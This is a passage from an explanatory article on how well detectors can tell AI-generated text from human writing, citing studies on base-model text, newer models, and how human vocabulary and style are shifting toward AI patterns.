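However, text that Pangram classifies as human may still be distinguishable from human writing. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained partly on base-model text was 97.33% accurate on that text and 100% accurate on text from some post-trained versions. The test was small, but it suggests that base-model text also has detectable features. Commercial developers have had little reason to train their detectors to recognize these features, because few customers encounter base-model text.

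Newer models aren't consistently harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used language models as detectors and found the newest generation's text somewhat harder to classify. Average accuracy was 72.8% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 80% on the older Llama 3.3. But newer models were also much better detectors. *LLMTrace* (2025) found the opposite trend. Its detectors scored higher on newer models' text, probably because they had been trained on few examples from the old ones.

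### Is human writing becoming more like AI?

TV would also fall if people began to write like language models, and there is good evidence that they have picked up some of the models' vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted speech so that the speakers were unlikely to be reading AI text aloud. Words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt some of its words.

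A few more uses of "delve" wouldn't necessarily cause errors in a detector that scores a whole passage. Written style has changed more broadly, though the cause is harder to establish. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) analyzed 638,937 scientific preprints. After November 2022, the trends in their abstracts shifted toward longer words, more em dashes and less deeply nested sentences. The paper doesn't attribute these changes to AI use. Some of the abstracts must be AI-written or AI-edited, so we can't tell from the averages how much the scientists' own writing has changed.

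People may also move away from AI style once they learn to recognize it. "Delve" became less common in the abstracts after its initial rise. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports a shift toward AI-like patterns in early 2023 that partly reversed by 2024, and suggests that writers were avoiding phrases associated with AI.

Essays written with and without AI still look different as groups. In a randomized trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by heavy AI users formed a small cluster on a map of the texts' meanings, while those written without AI were spread widely. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so this is only rough evidence of a large total variation distance (TV) between the two groups.

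Flags on recent writing aren't enough to settle the question. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector classified 6.6% of the text from students who weren't given access to AI as AI-generated. The researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from students using AI anyway, from ordinary false positives, or from students whose natural style resembles AI.

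The bound limits every detector, including future ones, but only for a given pair of human and AI sources. It doesn't measure how different those sources are today. Most of the low false positive rates in recent tests come from human texts written before ChatGPT, so they show that AI writing differs from how people wrote then. To check whether it still differs as much from how people write now, testers need recent texts known to be written without AI, such as essays from supervised exams.
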